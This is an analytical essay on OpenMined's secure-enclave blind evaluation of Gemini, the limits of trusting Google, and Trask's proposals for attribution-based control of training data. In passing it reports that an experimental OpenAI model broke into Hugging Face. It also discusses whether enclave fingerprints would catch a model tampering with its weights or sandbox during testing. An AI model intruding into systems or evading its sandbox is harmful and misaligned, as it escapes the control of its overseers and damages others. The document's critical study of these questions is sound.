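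Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still send the prompts to Google. Both sides therefore also have to approve the code, which may contain trade secrets. OpenMined's solution is to let each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list could include adding two grids of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator's list has to be stricter because the evaluator may receive the results, and its hidden code could copy parts of the model into them.

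Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it and sends the result to the recipients they agreed on. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other privileges.

### How far the testers had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemini test departed from this design in several ways. Gemini runs on Google's own code, and replacing it with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it could not inspect all the code that handled its prompts or confirm that the hidden parts kept to an agreed list.

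AVERI also could not fully check the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that produces the fingerprints from the code. But nobody outside Google can rebuild a particular version, because each build needs a private signing key. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation.

These gaps matter because an enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding against its users. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud provider has no interest in the data, but in the Gemini test the cloud provider was also the company being tested.

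| Role | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 Gemini test |
|---|---|---|
| Provided the model | Anthropic | Google |
| Ran the cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Made the processor | AMD | Intel |
| Made the graphics chip | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| Checked the attestation | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

Google might have been able to read the prompts without Intel's help. It could have put a copying function in the code that AVERI couldn't inspect, or altered the operating system and used its own service to certify the result. There is no sign that it did either, and it would have risked a scandal for a few test questions. Still, the cryptography was meant to replace reliance on Google's honesty, and AVERI's protection partly depended on it.

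Since 2025, security researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can extract secrets from current enclaves, and Google has physical access to the servers in its own data centres.

Even so, the test was an improvement on sending prompts through Google's ordinary interface, where a routine log could save them by accident. In the enclave, someone would probably have to steal them deliberately. The method is therefore much better at preventing accidental copying than at stopping a company that is determined to get the prompts.

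The 2024 rehearsal suggests that using a cloud neither side owns would be a partial remedy. Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with Gemini's weights, and it would still need to open its code to inspection.

### What the Gemini test leaves open

Trask and colleagues don't report scores from either tester, and neither does Google DeepMind's announcement. They also don't say how many prompts the testers used or how long the approvals took. Comparing the model's results on the reserved prompts with its results on AILuminate prompts that Google's systems had already processed could have shown whether leaks were inflating its results. Without that comparison, the test shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that it changes what anyone learns about a model.

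The test used a modest model. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it as the fastest and cheapest of the Gemini 2.5 family. That announcement was published 13 months before Google DeepMind announced the test, so the results came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone, which would take at least 13 chips like the 80-gigabyte H100 used in the test. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary details of a model. Trask and colleagues say that running inside an enclave reduces speed by less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, not from the test.

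They regard people as the main bottleneck, as in 2024, because legal agreements and code review took so much coordination. Beers and Toner had been more hopeful about this after the Dailymotion audit, which they said avoided the need for extensive legal review. Google had more to lose from a leak, since a model's weights are worth far more than a table of video recommendations.

Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test advanced models for skills such as hacking. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its sandbox, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the fingerprints they describe are taken as the software loads, so a later change in memory might not show up.

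Nobody independent has yet assessed the test in comparable detail. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, all from the five participating organisations and half of them from Google. Trask is listed under both Google and OpenMined. Google also funded PySyft early on, and OpenMined thanks Brundage for helping to guide the software over the years. Beers and Toner, who wrote the most detailed outside account of the earlier trials, work at a Georgetown University centre that also funded PySyft.

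In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as closer to a think tank than an auditor and says its pilots are meant to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". The Gemini test succeeded by that standard, since it put a proprietary model and a closed benchmark in the same enclave.

### An agreement with the US government

In March 2026, before Google announced its test, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The two will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay confidential for commercial or national security reasons. One possible use is to measure how much AI raises workers' productivity, which may require data that employers cannot release.

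The agreement covers research and does not require any company to open its models to inspection. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) names no developer that has agreed to take part, and any resulting standards will be voluntary.

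## Why does Trask want data owners to control what AI does with their data?

Trask thinks that owners keep much of the world's most useful data private because they lose all control over it once they share it. He wants them to decide, for each answer an AI system produces, whether it may draw on their data, and to earn money when it does. He argues that this would give AI far more data to learn from and take some power away from the companies that build it. In 2017, he planned a marketplace with a similar aim, where people could rent out their data.

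### The gradient marketplace

In an International Business Times article, *OpenMined*, Trask set out a plan for people to keep their data and sell gradients. A gradient is a list of changes to a model's weights that would reduce its errors on a particular set of data.

A data scientist would publish an encrypted model and offer a bounty for training it. On each person's computer, a program called a mine would download the model, train it on that person's data and send back a gradient. Sonar, a program running on the Ethereum blockchain, would then divide the bounty based on how much each person's data improved the model's accuracy (Sun Yin, *Introducing Open Mined*, 2017).

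Trask hoped the income might come to resemble a universal basic income. He wanted to use the blockchain only to keep ownership of such a valuable pool of data spread out, and did not plan to issue a coin. He expected the hardest part to be persuading people to gather their data in one place.

The project got as far as OpenMined's *Decentralized Machine Learning Client*, a proof of concept on a simulated blockchain. In notes on the design, anoff (2017) asked whether someone could cheat by scraping a website and collecting bounties on other people's data. The tentative answer was to pay verified profiles more, but anoff also wrote that the miners would not be identifiable.

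An OpenMined hackathon programme from February 2018 still listed Sonar for payment and reputation. By March 2019, TWIML described OpenMined as a project building tools for private and secure AI, without mentioning a blockchain or marketplace. OpenMined seems to have quietly dropped both, and the PyTorch grants went to its privacy software.

In the marketplace, a bounty paid for help with training a model, but whoever held the model's key decided what to use it for afterwards. Trask's later proposal tries to fix this problem too.

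### All answers or none

Suppose a hospital is willing to let its scans help doctors find tumours, but not help insurers set premiums. Once a developer has trained a model on the scans, the hospital cannot allow one use and refuse the other. It has to support every answer the model will give, or none. In *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), OpenMined argues that most owners choose none. This is another form of the bundling problem, in which uses are bundled together instead of facts.

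OpenMined blames copying and addition. Training starts with a copy of the data, which raises the copy problem. It then adds together small adjustments from millions of examples in the same weights. Addition hides where the adjustments came from, just as a total of 7 could come from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5.

Tracing the adjustments afterwards by brute force is infeasible. OpenMined estimates that there are up to (w·n)^t possible routes for w weights, n examples and t training steps. A small model with 1,000 weights and 1,000 examples could have up to 10^60 routes after ten steps. Researchers have developed shortcuts, such as influence functions, which estimate how much one example affected an answer, but these remain unreliable on large models.

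### Keeping the sources apart

Attribution-based control lets users choose which sources an AI draws on, and lets data owners choose which answers their data is used for. This is possible only if the model keeps the sources separate. OpenMined therefore wants to replace some of the model's addition with concatenation, which means storing 1 and 6 side by side instead of storing their sum, 7.

Part of the model would stay shared. Grammar, arithmetic and logic appear in almost every source and belong to nobody, so developers could go on mixing them. A company's manufacturing process would go in a separate part that the company controls. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy to separate the two kinds of information. Differential privacy adds noise that hides whatever is peculiar to one source, and the hidden information would go into that source's own part.

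The filter would not separate shared knowledge from source-specific knowledge cleanly. OpenMined gives the capital of France as an example of source-specific knowledge, but so many sources mention it that it would probably pass the filter. A newspaper's scoop would also pass once enough rivals had repeated it, and the newspaper could then no longer withhold it. Data owners would have no control over the shared part, which might hold much of what makes a model capable.

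When a user asks a question, the shared part draws on the separate ones. The simplest method is retrieval, in which the model looks up passages in an outside database before answering. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* (2026) describes a version for publishers, the Syft Protocol. A user could consult all news sources, only peer-reviewed journals or just the *Financial Times*. Each request goes to the publisher's own server, where the publisher can see who is asking, set a price, review the request or refuse it. The publisher can withdraw by no longer answering requests.

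This works for future answers but can't take back what the server has already sent. OpenMined promises that content never leaves the publisher's infrastructure, but it also lets publishers release a paragraph or a whole article. An AI company could keep those passages and train on them, which brings back the copy problem.

Withdrawal is even harder if the owners contribute trained weights instead of text. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), Trask and Lacey Strahm, OpenMined's head of policy, list model merging among the methods that already make attribution possible. A year later, OpenMined acknowledged in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that merging weights makes it much harder to recover sources or change permissions.

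Encryption is meant to stop the parties from spying on each other. Each owner would train its part inside a secure enclave. Users would encrypt their questions, and the owners' enclaves would process them unseen. Secure multi-party computation would then combine the results, and zero-knowledge proofs would show that each step ran correctly.

But an owner who can't read a question can't judge whether to support it. The owner would have to write rules for a program to apply inside the enclave, and a person could no longer review difficult requests.

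### What separation costs

OpenMined cites several experiments on accuracy. The three below all used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is one of the easiest tests in machine learning.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the method | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with differential privacy | 98.3% | 90% | 5.9 times |
| Federated learning, where sites hold different kinds of data | 98.69% | 96.29% | 2.8 times |
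| PATE, where separately trained models vote and noise is added | 99.2% | 98.5% | 1.9 times |

The number of mistakes nearly doubles or more in each case, even though the losses look small as percentages. PATE does best, but it is odd evidence for attribution because it adds noise to hide how any one model voted.

Language models provide better evidence. RETRO, a DeepMind model that consults a database of text, has 7.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This shows that a model can keep much of its knowledge outside its weights. But one company controlled RETRO's database, so the experiment did not test what happens when thousands of owners set their own rules and some leave. Trask and Strahm also point to FlexOlmo, which combines parts that different owners can train separately.

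OpenMined lists three assumptions that still need testing: that privacy filters can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that the source-specific knowledge can be divided by source, and that the parts can be recombined efficiently. It is therefore premature for Trask and Strahm to call the system "an achievable present reality".

They also compare the computing overhead to that of HTTPS, the encryption on ordinary websites, without giving a measurement. The comparison may be reasonable for enclaves, but it greatly understates the overhead of multi-party computation, which Trask has described as much slower. When a reader raised homomorphic encryption in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, Trask replied that adding encrypted updates together is fast. That is true, but running a whole network on encrypted data requires far more than addition.

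### A million times more data?

Trask and Strahm compare the data AI has used with all the data in the world. The largest training set they list, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, is about 180 terabytes, and they put the world's digitised data at 180 to 200 zettabytes. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so the world's data is about a billion times larger. They give both "million" and "billion" in the essay, but a million fits their comparison of the world's data with the Internet Archive, which holds about 100 petabytes.

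The larger problem is that the figure of 180 zettabytes seems to include repeated and short-lived data. It matches a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, of all data that people and machines would create, capture, copy or consume in 2025, which counts a film again each time someone streams it. IDC estimated that only 2% of the data from 2020 was kept into the next year. At that rate, 180 zettabytes shrinks to 3.6, or 20 million times Behemoth's training set. The figure of 200 comes from a separate forecast of stored data, so the range mixes two different totals.

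Trask and Strahm don't estimate how much of the data is duplicate, video or machine output. Bytes are a poor measure of any of these. An hour of high-definition video is roughly 3 gigabytes, while a transcript of an hour of speech is about 50 kilobytes, or 60,000 times smaller. The video's images contain information too, but not 60,000 times as much of the kind a language model learns from text.

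OpenMined's position paper compares text with text, which is fairer. It estimates that people produce 150 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, or about 55 quadrillion a year. The largest training sets it considers have about 20 trillion. A year's output is therefore about 2,750 times larger, although OpenMined gives the figure as 3,500. Even this estimate is shaky, because the same passage puts e-mail and instant messages alone at 1,850 trillion tokens a day, 12 times its daily total.

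So the gap for text is probably in the thousands, and much of the extra text is small talk. One Hacker News reader argued that petabytes of temperature readings would make a language model worse. Trask agreed "in spirit" but found it hard to believe that 200 terabytes could describe the world. He said whole categories are missing from today's models, with health the most obvious. The missing categories are a better argument than the headline figure, because a few million well-kept patient records could matter a great deal to a model that predicts cancer, whatever share of a zettabyte they fill.

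Trask and Strahm also warned that AI progress "risks stagnating" without access to such data. Progress has continued so far, and within about a year of their warning, an experimental OpenAI model was capable enough to break into Hugging Face.

### Power, copyright and false answers

"Whoever controls an AI's training data gets to decide how that model will behave," Trask told *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in remarks quoted by OpenMined. A few people at each AI company currently have that control. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* presents ABC as a way for democracies to pool data and computing power without a central "AI Manhattan Project".

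Giving owners a veto would weaken the companies' control over data, but it wouldn't necessarily spread power evenly, because somebody would still have to build the shared model and the software that picks sources for users who don't choose their own. OpenMined warns publishers that Facebook began by offering them traffic and ended up setting the terms. A popular directory of sources could do the same.

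The copyright argument is simpler. OpenMined counts over 70 pending lawsuits, and publishers have few good alternatives to suing. In one study OpenMined cites, news sites that blocked AI crawlers lost 23% of their traffic. Licensing brings in money, but the publisher loses control once it hands over its archive. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, for example, is worth $250 million over five years. Charging for each answer would give publishers a lasting income and a reason to settle, though it would do nothing about copies companies have already made.

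OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* (2026) takes the economic argument further, arguing that if a few models absorb everything, researchers and journalists will lose the incentive to find things out, and the models will eventually run short of new information. OpenMined wants owners to release information in measured portions, such as the evidence behind an article instead of the article itself. It admits that nobody has yet worked out what a portion would consist of or how to divide creative work this way.

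As for false answers, a medical student who can restrict a model to peer-reviewed journals can at least check where a claim came from. The model may still misreport the journal, and Creative Commons notes that when a model generates its own supporting quotations, there is no full guarantee that they match the source. Private records can also be false, as another Hacker News reader pointed out, citing Enron and Theranos. Trask accepted this but replied that most propaganda is public.

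### Who would build it, and who would pay?

Trask and Strahm want the US government to start the network, as it did with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would fund a small team to assemble a working system. The National Science Foundation would subsidise early users if they adopted it across their whole institution, and NIST would write international standards.

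They argue that companies with large private stores of data have no incentive to build a shared network, just as computer makers had none to connect their machines in the 1960s. Yet they expect AI labs to join willingly once the network exists, because the labs need the data. Labs that have run out of alternatives may do so, but a lab that can scrape the web, buy licences or generate synthetic data has less reason to let thousands of outsiders switch off parts of its product. OpenMined reports pilots with news publishers, book publishers and academic institutions, but names no AI developer among them.

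Payment drew the strongest objections on Hacker News. One reader wrote that only "a special kind of fool" would expect honest payment from companies that had taken the original training data without paying. Trask answered that the proposal relies on enforcement instead of trust. A publisher's server can refuse to answer until a company pays, but it cannot detect a company using an old copy of the data. A fee per request also pays a source for being consulted, whether or not it helped. The cheat from 2017 is also still possible, since someone could fill a server with other people's articles and charge for them. A digital signature would show who supplied an article but not who wrote it.

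### Would it make AI safer?

OpenMined claims that attribution-based control would also help with safety, including the risk of losing control of AI. The claim is most convincing for dangerous data. A laboratory could keep its research on deadly viruses on its own server, answer queries from vaccine researchers and refuse everyone else, which is impossible once the research is in a model's weights.

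That protection fails if another source supplies the same facts, or if the model can work them out with the reasoning skills in its shared part. A source's veto can also do harm. For example, a drug company could withdraw its trial data from any answer that questioned its products. OpenMined concedes that in systems that combine several models, users can evade safety controls by choosing the least restricted one.

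In its essay on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenMined proposes a more modest benefit. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests to process logs full of malicious code. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that it could run itself. OpenMined suggests that verifiable proof of who was asking and where the logs came from could have justified a narrow exception. That is probably true, but a provider could check a customer's identity and signed logs without separating any sources inside its model.
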